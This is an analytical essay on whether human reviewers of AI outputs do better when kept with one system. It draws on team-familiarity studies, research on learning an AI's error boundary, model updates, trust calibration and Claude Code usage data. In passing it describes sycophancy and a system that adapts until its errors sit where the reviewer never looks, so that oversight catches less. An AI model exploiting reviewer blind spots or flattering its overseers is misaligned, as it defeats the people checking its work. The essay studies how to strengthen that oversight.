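Experienced paramedics develop their own methods for problems that no manual covers, so a recruit who works with ten of them can compare ten ways of doing the job. Two paramedics who have never worked together also have to agree on how to carry an elderly patient down a narrow staircase before they start, and they may find a better way while discussing it. Akşin and colleagues expect each additional partner to add less, because there is less left to learn.

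Because the hospital has a standard procedure, paramedics have fewer methods to discover there and less freedom to use them. Akşin and colleagues argue that paramedics depart from the procedure only when they are fairly sure that doing so will help, which takes experience. In their example, a crew member who goes through everything on the form is least likely to leave out something critical, while a highly experienced one can save time by mentioning only what the nurse needs for the next decision.

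This example shows why the results are hard to apply to oversight. Going through the whole form guards against omissions, but the researchers measured time rather than omissions. A reviewer of AI outputs who had learned from many partners which checks to skip would also be faster, but might catch fewer errors.

### How much the ambulance result can support

Akşin and colleagues then used their estimates to simulate two staffing policies. In one, each recruit has a permanent partner from the start. In the other, recruits rotate among all the senior paramedics at their station. The permanent pairs would spend 33.2 minutes at the scene and 17.2 at the hospital, while the rotating crews would spend 29.5 and 16.2. Rotation would save about 4.7 minutes out of 50.4, or 9.2%.

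According to the published coefficients, working with a permanent partner cuts about 1.5 minutes from the time at the scene through familiarity but adds about 5.2 minutes through lack of exposure.

When the researchers left exposure out of their model, permanent pairs appeared to be 1.15 minutes faster at the scene and 0.62 minutes faster at the hospital. The estimated benefit of familiarity at the scene was slightly smaller in this model, at about 0.6 seconds per shared trip. The recommendation reversed because the model no longer accounted for the exposure people lose by keeping the same partner. Earlier studies of familiarity generally did not measure exposure, so their finding that familiar teams do better could be correct and still lead to the wrong advice for managers.

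The direction of the result is more credible than the 9.2%. Akşin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.66 to 3.77 minutes for the difference at the scene, which is far too narrow to include the uncertainty in their estimates. One of those estimates, the 5.3-minute effect of exposure, has an interval of roughly 1.3 to 9.4 minutes. The simulated rosters are also more extreme than most of the data. Concentration was 1 for the permanent pairs and 0.03 for the rotating crews, but it averaged 0.30 in the data.

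The result is also limited to beginners. If both effects stayed linear, a permanent pair would need about 370 shared trips to make up for the lack of exposure to other partners, and no recruit made more than 248 with one partner that year. The balance might well differ for senior paramedics, who have already had many partners, but Akşin and colleagues leave that question to future studies.

### Partners who are not equals

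Paramedics on an ambulance crew do much the same job, but roles in a hospital emergency department differ in skill and authority. *Learning in Temporary Teams* (Kim, Song and Valentine, 2023) examines one such department. Attendings are the senior doctors in charge, residents are doctors in training, and nurses carry out much of the care. The department formed teams from whoever was available and assigned patients to them in turn. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, the data covered 111,491 visits and 4,572 different teams.

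Teams whose members had worked together before moved patients through faster, as in other studies. The effect of partner exposure depended on whose exposure it was and to whom:

| Whose experience | With more attendings | With more nurses | With more residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendings | not reported | faster | slower |
| Nurses | slower | not reported | slower |
| Residents | slower | faster | not reported |

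Song's explanation is that residents learn from nurses how the department works, such as how to get a report back from the laboratory or whom to call when a machine breaks. Attendings are short of time and may involve residents in a treatment plan without explaining much. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Across Hierarchies and Boundaries*, adds that trainees may find it harder to question someone senior. A resident who moves from one attending to another may therefore have to adapt to each one's preferences without learning the reasons for them.

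For residents, these effects were weaker when a case followed a structured workflow, such as a broken leg that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The ambulance study similarly found that standard procedure at handover limited what recruits could gain from exposure, at least at first. The two studies may differ partly because of measurement. Akşin and colleagues point out that the earlier emergency department results relied on the number of partners rather than on how evenly a person's experience was spread.

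Song expects the findings to apply in many workplaces with a strict hierarchy and defined roles. AI review has both, but it is not obvious which member of the hospital team an AI system resembles. A coding agent carries out instructions, as a nurse does, but the nurses in Song's account helped by volunteering what they knew. A developer who reviews only the finished code from five agents may learn about five sets of errors, or may just have to get used to five styles.

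### When a member is replaced

The ambulance estimates give a rough idea of how much a new partner slows the work at first. If a recruit who has made 100 trips with one partner is paired with a stranger, the crew would take about 1.4 minutes longer at the scene, or 5% of the average time. At three trips a shift, the new pair would need about 33 shifts to become as familiar as the old one. Meanwhile, the recruit's wider exposure would begin to offset the loss.

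In an experiment reported in *Changes in team composition after a break*, Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2006) studied teams that operated a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. After a break, some teams came back with the same members and others with mixed membership. Mixing and a longer break both hurt performance immediately after the break, but the loss was short-lived. Mixing also improved team process, which the researchers used to measure how well the team thought together.

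They think this happened because mixing the teams disrupted their established ways of coordinating, and the members became more flexible as they developed new ones. Gorman and Cooke (2011) returned to the subject in *Changes in team cognition after a retention interval: The benefits of mixing it up*. The 2006 results show a brief loss of performance and a gain in process, which is promising but is not the same as a gain in performance. The claim that mixed teams are more adaptable is an inference from these two results.

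A team may also fail to adjust when its members change. Lewis and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, examined how a group can use both the knowledge its remaining members share and the expertise a newcomer brings. A group may instead go on relying on knowledge that left with a former member. Suppose three people check the financial reports that an AI system drafts, and two of them have always left the currency conversions to the third. If a tax specialist replaces that person, the other two may still assume that someone is checking the conversions. The specialist doesn't know that this was part of the job, and nobody thinks to ask the specialist about tax. Errors in the conversions then get through even though the team has as many reviewers as before.

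Other experiments suggest that outsiders can help a group think of ideas it would otherwise miss. Akşin and colleagues describe one in which Gruenfeld and colleagues sent a member of an essay-writing group to work with other groups for a while. After that person returned, the members who had stayed came up with significantly more ideas. Choi and Thompson found that groups whose membership changed produced more ideas, and more varied ones, than groups that stayed the same. A review team might likewise think of more ways a system could fail, though it might still miss the actual failures.

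### What is left of the first premise

Familiar teams generally did better in these studies, which is consistent with the first premise. Akşin and colleagues found that familiar crews were faster even after accounting for recruits' experience.

In a randomised trial with 33 residents and 91 nurses at a large teaching hospital, Iyasere, Wing and colleagues (2022, *Effect of Increased Interprofessional Familiarity on Team Performance, Communication, and Psychological Safety*) also found that greater familiarity improved team performance. Random assignment, which the research on software firms and airlines lacked, makes it unlikely that the better teams simply chose to stay together.

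But the premise does not by itself justify keeping people together, because people who stay with one partner have less time to work with others. For new paramedics in unpredictable situations, working with many partners appears to have helped more than getting to know one. In the emergency department, the value of additional partners depended on their role. An organisation that assigns a new reviewer to one AI system for a year should therefore consider what the reviewer could have learned from other systems and reviewers in that time. The ambulance and hospital studies suggest that this loss can be large, but both measured speed, so they do not show how it would affect the catch rate.

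## Whether a reviewer can come to know an AI system that keeps changing

The second premise is that people also benefit from familiarity when their partner is an AI system, and that the system stays the same long enough for them to get to know it. A nurse who learns a surgeon's habits can use that knowledge for years, but a radiologist who learns an AI system's faults just as thoroughly may find that an update has replaced them with different ones.

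### What there is to learn

The most useful thing a reviewer can learn about an AI system is its error boundary. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write it as a function that gives, for each case, whether the system's output is right:

f: (x, h(x)) → {true, false}

Here x is the case and h(x) is the system's output for it. The reviewer has a mental version of h, based only on what the reviewer can see. A doctor may know that a patient skips their medication, which the system's records do not mention, and the system may have test results the doctor has not read.

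Bansal and colleagues used an online game about an assembly line to study how people learn an error boundary. In each round, an AI system labels an object as defective or not. The player can accept the label or press a button that always gives the correct answer. Accepting a right label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and pressing the button earns nothing. If the system is right 80% of the time, a player who accepts everything earns nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so the only way to make money is to learn when the system fails.

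The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so players could not get better at the task itself, and any improvement had to come from knowing the partner. The studies of software teams and surgeons could not separate these two sources of improvement as cleanly.

Players improved with more rounds. One player had a system that failed on all small circles. The player first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After another mistake on a red one, the player worked out that colour did not matter. Most of this player's wrong decisions came before round 45.

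Players learned simple boundaries more easily. They scored higher when the system failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

The consistency of the system's errors mattered even more. In some versions of the game, the system was always right outside the faulty category and wrong on 70%, 85% or 100% of the objects inside it. The share of players who chose the best action eventually reached 100% in these versions, although less consistent errors made learning harder. In another version, the system was wrong on 85% of objects inside the category and 15% of those outside it, and the share barely rose, staying close to 50%.

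The payoffs may explain part of that last result, because they gave players little reward for learning the boundary. A player who knew it perfectly would still earn an average of only 1 cent by accepting a label outside the faulty category (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who were not trying, which somewhat inflates the successes and makes the failure in the inconsistent version more striking.

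Errors that follow a rule can still look random to a reviewer. Bansal and colleagues point out that cases which differ for the AI system may look identical to the person, who then cannot see why the system sometimes fails. A radiologist might find that a system misses one faint bleed in five, with nothing on the screen to distinguish the bleeds it misses from those it catches. Working with the system for more months would teach the radiologist how often it misses faint bleeds, but not which ones it is likely to miss.

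There is still little evidence on this point. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on human factors, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors. The players in the game also saw the result of each choice immediately, which few reviewers do.

### Knowledge that reviewers can share

What one reviewer learns about an AI model may be useful to thousands of others working with the same version at the same time, whereas a nurse's knowledge of one surgeon is useful only in that surgeon's operations.

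Suppose a fault affects one report in 2,000. A radiologist who checks 40 reports a day would meet it about once every 50 working days, and might take a year to see a pattern. A hundred radiologists using the same system would together meet it about twice a day. If they recorded the errors they found in a shared list, they could identify the fault within a few weeks and warn everyone, including new colleagues.

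Developers can also supply this kind of knowledge. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers use what they learn from testing to give users "behavior descriptions", which are details of how a system performs on particular groups of cases.

Such lists weaken the case for stable pairing, but they are least useful for local faults. A hospital with an unusual scanner may get errors that no other hospital gets, and only its own staff can find them. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. A developer may sense from the tone of a coding agent's summary that the agent has skipped a test, but be unable to write a rule that a newcomer could follow.

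An organisation can estimate how much this knowledge helps by giving newcomers the list and comparing their catch rate with that of long-standing reviewers on the same cases. If the two rates are close, the list contains most of the knowledge that matters.

### When an update moves the errors

An update can make both the list and the reviewer's experience out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Despite the higher overall accuracy, the doctor may now make worse decisions about some of these patients.

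In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to a reviewer's knowledge. They call an update locally compatible if the new version is right on every case where the reviewer trusted the old version and the old version was right. A globally compatible update is right on every case the old version got right, so it is safe whatever a particular reviewer has learned. Few updates will meet that standard, so they also define a score for how close an update comes:

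compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90, but the new one fails on 8 of the 80 that the old one got right. Both versions are right on 72 cases, so the compatibility is 72/80, or 0.90. Suppose also that a reviewer has learned the old error boundary perfectly, checks the 20 cases the old version got wrong, recognises every error, and accepts the other 80 unread. The table compares this reviewer, working the same way after the update, with a newcomer who checks 20 cases at random.

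| | Old version, experienced reviewer | New version, same habits | New version, random checks (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 cases | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Errors passed unseen | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The system makes half as many errors as before, but the experienced reviewer, who used to miss none, now misses 8 and does no better than the newcomer.

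The tie follows from a general rule. If a₁ is the old version's accuracy, a₂ the new version's accuracy and C the compatibility, the experienced reviewer's catch rate after the update is:

catch rate = 1 − (1 − C) × a₁ ÷ (1 − a₂)

Checking the same number of cases at random gives a catch rate of 1 − a₁. The experienced reviewer does better only if C is greater than a₂. If the new errors were unrelated to the old ones, the new version would be right on 90% of the cases the old one got right, just as it is on all cases. In this example, then, the reviewer's old knowledge is worthless at a compatibility of 0.90. At 0.95, the catch rate would be 60%.

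Bansal and colleagues measured the compatibility of updates by training simple classifiers on 200 examples, then new ones on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. Every new classifier ranked cases by risk better than its predecessor, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. They did not report the accuracy figures needed to compare these scores with the threshold above. The range is also a poor guide to a typical update today, because the jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is large and these classifiers are far simpler than the systems that write code or draft medical reports.

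Developers can improve the score if they train for it. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors to the usual training objective and found that they could raise compatibility somewhat without a significant loss of accuracy. Raising it further reduced accuracy.

They also tested updates on people, using the assembly-line game. Players worked with a system for 75 rounds, then with an updated version for another 75. The update raised the system's accuracy from 80% to 85%. After a compatible update, a system that had failed on all blue squares might fail only on small ones, while after an incompatible update it made errors on objects it had previously got right.

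Compatible updates improved the players' results. Players who received an incompatible update did worse than players who kept the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn a new boundary. Their results fell and then settled. In a longer experiment, the better system might have overtaken the old one, so this is evidence that results suffer during relearning, not that the loss is permanent.

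### Whether reviewers notice

When a human colleague leaves, the rest of the team knows. An AI system may keep the same name and screen after an update, so a reviewer can go on working as if it were the old system. Players in the game could tell that something had changed when they unexpectedly lost 16 cents, but a radiologist who never hears a patient's final diagnosis gets no such warning.

People also tend to assume that an update has made a system better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

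Solomon and colleagues tested ways to correct this. Participants watched a software agent move around a grid, where it gained points for some coloured balls and lost points for others and for stepping into lava. They corrected its moves, and a program then replaced the agent's policy, its rule for choosing moves, with the available policy that best matched the corrections. The new policy could be better or worse, and the researchers told most participants this before the participants decided whether to adopt it.

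One group got only a notice that the agent had changed. The other groups saw the old and new versions side by side on either the grid they had just corrected, a random grid, or the grid where the two versions' scores differed most. Participants who saw the grid with the largest difference were significantly better at telling whether the update had helped, and the researchers report that this comparison was especially useful when the update had done harm.

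An organisation could do something similar with past cases. In the 100-case example, the new version corrects 18 old errors and introduces 8 new ones, so the reviewer would need to study only 26 cases to see what had changed. The hard part is identifying them. Solomon and colleagues could use a scoring rule to determine which version did better, whereas a hospital would need confirmed diagnoses. Without those diagnoses, the hospital could still show the radiologist every case where the two versions disagree.

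Simply telling users about an update takes less effort, and according to Solomon and colleagues, Pareek and colleagues found that it can help restore users' trust after failures. This is both useful and risky for oversight, because the notice can help restore trust whether or not the failures have stopped.

### How long a version needs to last

Whether updates come too fast depends on how quickly a reviewer learns, which depends on how common each fault is. Suppose a radiologist must see a fault five times, and find out each time that it was an error, before recognising it reliably. At 40 reports a day, a fault that affects one report in 200 appears every five working days, so learning it takes 25 working days, while learning a fault that affects one report in 2,000 takes 250 working days.

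If the supplier replaces the model every six months, or about 125 working days, the radiologist can use what they learn about the common fault for roughly 100 of those days. Working alone, the radiologist will probably never learn the rare fault. If monthly updates changed the error boundary completely, each new version would arrive after about 21 working days, before the radiologist had learned even the common fault.

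The figure of five sightings is a guess, but the comparison holds for other values. Stable pairing is most useful for common faults in versions that stay in use for a long time, or for faults that persist from one version to the next. For rare faults and frequent updates, shared lists and systematic tests matter more than one person's memory. A reviewer keeps some knowledge through every update, such as which mistakes would be most dangerous for patients, but this is mostly knowledge of the work and would be just as useful with another system.

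An organisation that can choose when to update may also have a reason to wait until it can show the reviewer what has changed. In the 100-case example, the experienced reviewer lets through no errors with the old version but 8 with the new one, until they relearn its boundary.

### Replacing a human teammate with an AI

The players in the assembly-line game had an AI partner from the start. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) studied what happens when an AI replaces a human partner in an existing team.

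Each of 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds of a video game, collecting ingredients for a recipe while trying not to collide with a second team on the same screen. After the sixth round, the game's built-in automated player replaced one person in some teams. When each played alone, the automated player did better than 97% of the human players, averaging 7.5 ingredients a round to their 6.4. Kogut gave the main figures in a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review.

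Even so, the teams that received it did worse at first.

| Round after the change | Ingredients collected, compared with unchanged teams |
|---|---|
| First | 8% fewer |
| Second to fifth | about 4% fewer |
| Sixth | no difference |

Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that players found it harder to anticipate one another and collided more often. The loss was concentrated in low- and medium-skill teams. Highly skilled teams did not suffer, and Kogut said they collected slightly more than before.

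Any new partner might have caused some of this disruption. The *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"* (Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut, 2019) accounts for this by giving a third of the teams an AI player, giving another third a new human player, and leaving the rest unchanged. The gap between the teams with a new human and the unchanged teams measures the disruption from losing a familiar partner. The gap between the teams with an AI and those with a new human measures how much the AI adds to that disruption. The abstract of a working-paper version of *Super Mario Meets AI* confirms that the researchers randomised both kinds of newcomer.

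When the interviewer asked Kogut about disruption, however, he gave no figure for teams with a new human. He described the all-human teams that shared a screen with an AI player, which also did worse in the first round even though their membership had not changed. Their losses contributed as much to the overall decline as those of the teams with the AI. Kogut said that only an AI newcomer disrupted the neighbouring team in this way. This suggests that an AI newcomer has some effect of its own, but leaves open how much of the 8% a human newcomer would also have caused.

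The recovery gives some support to the second premise, since people learned within six one-minute rounds to work around a partner they could not discuss tactics with. But they were coordinating with the AI and did not have to judge whether its work was right, so the result provides little evidence about catching errors. The AI also stayed the same after it arrived.

Although the players' scores recovered, they reported a lack of trust in the AI and were more suspicious of it after playing with it than before. A manager who asked them how the partnership was going would have got a misleading answer.

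The plan also included a comparison between players who kept the same partner throughout the first six rounds and players who changed partners in each of those rounds. Perkowski and colleagues expected the fixed pairs to rely on unspoken routines, which would make it harder for them to incorporate an AI. Neither version's abstract reports a result for this comparison. Kogut has suggested that written protocols may help firms add AI to teams, which would fit the prediction, but he offered this as advice.

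### Trust that follows a reviewer to another system

A reviewer who moves to a different AI system brings expectations from the last one. Automation researchers use the term "system-wide trust" for a tendency to treat several automated aids as one, so that the behaviour of one aid changes how much people trust the rest. A radiologist whose head-scan system worked well for a year might then check a new chest-scan system too lightly from the first day. A developer might waste hours checking a good coding agent after a bad month with a worse one.

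People's expectations affect how they work with a new AI teammate. Larson (2021), in *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, had 63 teams solve problems first by themselves and then with "Vero", an apparent AI that a hidden person operated from a script. Team members' prior expectations of an AI teammate influenced how they fitted Vero into their shared understanding of who knew what. Larson did not vary the members' earlier experience with other systems, so we cannot tell from the experiment where the expectations came from.

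Zhang and colleagues' finding that users keep their trust after a harmful update is more relevant, but it concerns two versions of one system. If trust also carries over from one product to another, reassignment has a drawback that the studies of human teams do not measure. This drawback would be greatest in the first weeks, when the reviewer has almost no evidence about the new system and a list of its known faults would be most useful.

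### An AI system that adapts to its reviewer

Some AI systems store information about the people who use them, so a system may adapt to its reviewer just as the reviewer adapts to it. This can help, since a coding agent with a record of a reviewer's corrections may stop repeating the same mistakes.

A record of one person's preferences could worsen sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to give people answers they will like at the expense of accuracy. The experiment by Solomon and colleagues shows a simple version of this problem. Their program chose the policy that agreed best with a participant's corrections, but that policy could score worse on the task.

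Adaptation could also reduce errors only where the reviewer looks. Suppose a system drafts financial reports for a reviewer who always checks the currency conversions and never opens the footnotes. At first each batch has 10 errors in the conversions and 10 in the footnotes, and the reviewer catches the first 10. The system adapts to the corrections until only 2 conversion errors remain in each batch. The reviewer now sees far fewer mistakes and may conclude that the system has become reliable, but the 10 footnote errors still get through. The catch rate has fallen from 50% to 17%, even though the reviewer checks the same things as before. If the reviewer responds by checking less, more errors will get through.

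This risk follows from how such a system would learn, and its size in practice is a separate question. An organisation can investigate it by running the same cases with the stored information switched on and off, then having someone who does not know which is which look for errors in both sets of outputs. If the results differ, reviewers can no longer rely fully on a shared list of faults, because each is working with a slightly different system.

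The organisation can also keep an experienced reviewer in place and clear the system's memory of that person. If it replaces the reviewer but keeps the memory, the newcomer inherits a system that has adapted to the previous reviewer's blind spots.

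## Whether repeated use makes trust more accurate or only higher

A radiologist's trust in an AI system will probably change over a year of using it. Whether that change helps the hospital catch errors depends on what the radiologist has learned.

Suppose the system drafts 1,000 reports, 50 of them wrong. The radiologist has time to check 200 and recognises every error in the reports they check. If they pick those 200 at random, they will catch 10 errors on average, a catch rate of 20%. Repeated use could change this in three ways:

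- Trust rises. The radiologist feels safer and checks only 100 reports, which catches 5 errors (10%).
- Trust comes to match the system's reliability overall. The radiologist learns that 5% of reports are wrong, which helps in deciding how much time to spend on checking. But 200 random checks still catch 10 errors.
- The radiologist learns which cases to doubt. If 30 of the 50 errors are in the 100 reports on patients with metal implants, checking all of those and 100 of the other 900 catches about 32 errors (64%).

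Reviewers can catch a larger share of errors without checking more only if they learn which cases to doubt, so the third premise depends on that learning. Most research on repeated use has instead measured how much people trust a system, which is much easier to ask about.

### Trust can rise or fall with use

Trust seems to rise over a single piece of work. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 people wrote with a language model and rated their trust as they went. Trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, mainly among people who had started with low trust. Some of that rise could be a statistical effect, since people who give an unusually low first rating tend to give a more typical one later.

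Longer studies have less consistent results. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that 17% of students had lower trust in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot after first using it, but 37% did after extended use. Office staff at a US state transport agency used AI assistants for eight weeks, and their trust hardly changed (*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, 2026).

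Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a panel of 1,007 Americans whom researchers surveyed six times, roughly two months apart, about their favourite AI system. The podcast network WRKdefined published an abstract reporting results from what appears to be the same panel. Over ten months, people became less willing to hand tasks to AI, especially for personal matters, while delegation of professional writing stayed fairly stable.

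The abstract describes this as calibration, but the results don't establish that. Willingness to delegate could have fallen because people learned what the systems do badly or because the novelty wore off. Only 434 of the 1,007 people answered the sixth survey, and those who stayed may differ from those who left.

People's reliance on AI can also grow while their attitudes towards it weaken. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their dependence on AI higher after more than a year, but their positive and negative attitudes towards it had both weakened. An organisation that surveyed only attitudes would have missed the growing dependence.

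The people most like professional reviewers are the logistics experts whom Kahr and colleagues studied at work with an AI planning system. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that these experts came to trust the system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust seemed to depend on the system's performance, transparency and consistency, and on their own values. This trust may be sensible if the experts knew where the imperfections were and worked around them. But consistency is a poor guide to accuracy, because a system can make the same mistake repeatedly.

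### Matching a system's overall reliability

Laboratory tasks with known answers let researchers compare trust with performance. Kahr and colleagues did this with repeated legal decisions. De Jong reports that trust depended on how accurate the AI was, the kind of explanation it gave, and when its errors came. The effect of accuracy is encouraging, but the effect of timing is harder to justify, because two errors in twenty decisions is the same error rate whether the errors come early or late. Later errors should count for more only if the system may have changed.

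Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, looked more closely at how people revise their estimates. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made ten decisions with an AI system in each of three areas: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The researchers compared these estimates with a standard rule for learning from evidence:

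expected accuracy = (S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the person's first estimate, S is the weight they give it, measured in observations, and c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers they have seen since. If someone expects 80% accuracy, gives that expectation the weight of ten observations, and then sees five right and five wrong answers, their new estimate should be (8 + 5) ÷ 20, or 65%.

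Participants did not change their estimate of the system's accuracy after 67% of the decisions. They were more likely to change it when the result was far from what they expected, and less likely to when their estimate was already high. The table shows the average gap between people's estimates and the system's actual accuracy on a task.

| | At the start of a task | After ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
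| People who never changed an estimate | 29.5 points | 29.5 points |
| People who changed at least one | 30.5 points | 21.1 points |

The people who never changed an estimate had seen results just as surprising as everyone else's. Biswas and colleagues point out that some of them may have changed their minds without bothering to move the slider. Even so, the people who did change their estimates were still off by 21 points after ten rounds with immediate feedback. Ten rounds is short, and a reviewer who works with a system for months might get closer. But an organisation cannot assume that repeated use alone will make everyone's trust accurate.

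*The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies in which participants estimated companies' credit ratings with AI advice over three sessions and learned how accurate they and the AI had been. Over time, the estimates they made before seeing the advice became closer to the AI's and more accurate. However, the AI outperformed the people, according to a summary of the research paper *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*. So the participants could have become more accurate on average just by moving towards the AI's estimates, without learning when the AI was wrong.

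This kind of learning could make a reviewer worse at catching the system's errors. In an invented example, a system is right on 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer working alone is right on 72 of those 90 and on 8 of the 10 that the system gets wrong, for an accuracy of 80%. After a year of imitating the system, the reviewer is right on 88 of the 90 but on only 2 of the 10. Their accuracy has risen to 90%, but they now catch 2 of the system's errors instead of 8. The credit-rating results do not show whether anything like this happened, but the example shows that higher accuracy is not enough to establish better review.

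### Learning which cases to doubt

The best evidence that people can learn which cases an AI system gets wrong still comes from the assembly-line game of Bansal and colleagues. Players learned when to override the system, but they had immediate feedback, and they failed when the system's errors did not follow a clear rule.

Most evidence from more realistic work is self-reported. Over time, the students using Copilot agreed more strongly that they understood how it behaved and knew what it would do next. More of them also reported a fall in trust, so they may have been learning where it fails. But they were rating their own understanding, and were not asked to predict which of Copilot's suggestions were wrong.

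In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who were more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in the output at the end of a session (a correlation of 0.68), but their comfort had no significant correlation with the graded validity or completeness of the work. The published p-values imply only about 20 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on quality.

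How a person uses a system may matter more than how long they have used it. Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players' use of AI feedback over time. According to de Jong, whether players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with the feedback. The players were learning chess, so the study does not directly show whether people learn to recognise an AI's mistakes. But it suggests that two reviewers who each have a year's experience may have learned very different amounts.

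### Why reviewers need to find out whether they were right

Participants in most of the laboratory tasks above found out the right answers, but many reviewers do not. Biswas and colleagues summarise Lu and Yin as finding that people who get little feedback on an AI system's performance fall back on rules of thumb that can lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance. One tempting rule is to judge the system by how often it agrees with you. A reviewer who follows it and shares one of the system's blind spots will trust the system most where both miss the problem.

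Without outcome feedback, a reviewer sees only the errors they catch:

errors seen = errors made × catch rate

If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 reports and the radiologist catches 30 of them (60%), the radiologist may conclude that the system is 97% accurate, when the true figure is 95%. Suppose the radiologist finds only 15 errors in the next 1,000 reports. The system may have improved and made 25 errors, of which the radiologist again caught 60%, or it may have made 50 again while the radiologist's catch rate fell to 30%.

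The radiologist has the same evidence whether the system has improved or the catch rate has fallen. Less checking might be reasonable in the first case but would make matters worse in the second. Another year with the same system won't show which has happened, because the radiologist still won't know about the errors they miss.

Outcome feedback on a sample of cases can show whether the system has improved or the radiologist has started to miss more errors. Suppose the hospital confirms the diagnoses in a random 200 of the 985 accepted reports. About 2 should be wrong if the system has improved, and about 7 if the radiologist is missing more errors. The sample has to be random because complaints or bad outcomes would reveal only the errors that caused visible harm.

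Feedback can also be one-sided. A developer who accepts a coding agent's change may later find that it broke something, but one who refuses a command seldom learns whether it would have been harmless. This makes over-reliance easier to correct than under-reliance. A radiologist whose supervisor checks only the reports the radiologist rejected has the opposite problem, because the supervisor can catch mistaken rejections but not mistaken approvals.

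The case for stable pairing is therefore much weaker where reviewers get no outcome feedback.

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

The largest body of data on how oversight changes with experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, a coding agent that then asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving anything (full auto-approval) in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

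Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they oversee agents. Instead of approving each step, they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong, possibly with better instincts for when to do so. This benign reading implies that they have learned which actions to doubt.

The worrying interpretation is that experienced users check less. A new user can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval, but a user with full auto-approval can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if users objected less often overall. Users may also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors, such as a change of plan.

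The next table shows how the same data could fit both readings. The interruption rates are Anthropic's, applied to 1,000 turns, and everything else is invented. For simplicity, the new user approves every action by hand and the experienced user approves none.

| Per 1,000 turns | New user | Experienced user, benign reading | Experienced user, worrying reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that contain an error | 100 | 100 | 100 |
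| Turns the user interrupts | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Errors stopped by interrupting | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Errors refused at an approval request | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Anthropic would need to know which turns contained errors to tell the two readings apart, and its figures do not include that.

The rise in auto-approval may also be weak evidence of learning. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was a very heavy user. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it by then. Anthropic notes that some users may just have been changing the default settings to suit themselves.

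Between August and December, Anthropic's staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less often is the right response to a system that makes fewer errors. But the success rate does not measure how many errors the staff missed, so this is only weak evidence that their trust became more accurate.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), raises a different possibility, that knowledge of the work matters more than knowledge of the agent. It used Claude to rate users' expertise in about 400,000 sessions. The ratings measured expertise at the task rather than time spent with Claude Code, so an experienced engineer asking a first question about a new programming language counted as a beginner.

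Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Experts also let the agent take more actions per instruction, about 12 compared with five for novices, so giving an agent more freedom is not necessarily a sign of carelessness.

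If task expertise explains these differences, a reviewer would keep most of the advantage when moved to another AI system. The result is less solid than the sample size suggests. Claude based its ratings partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which may depend on how well the session was going. Anthropic also could not observe what happened to the code afterwards.

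### How much evidence one reviewer collects

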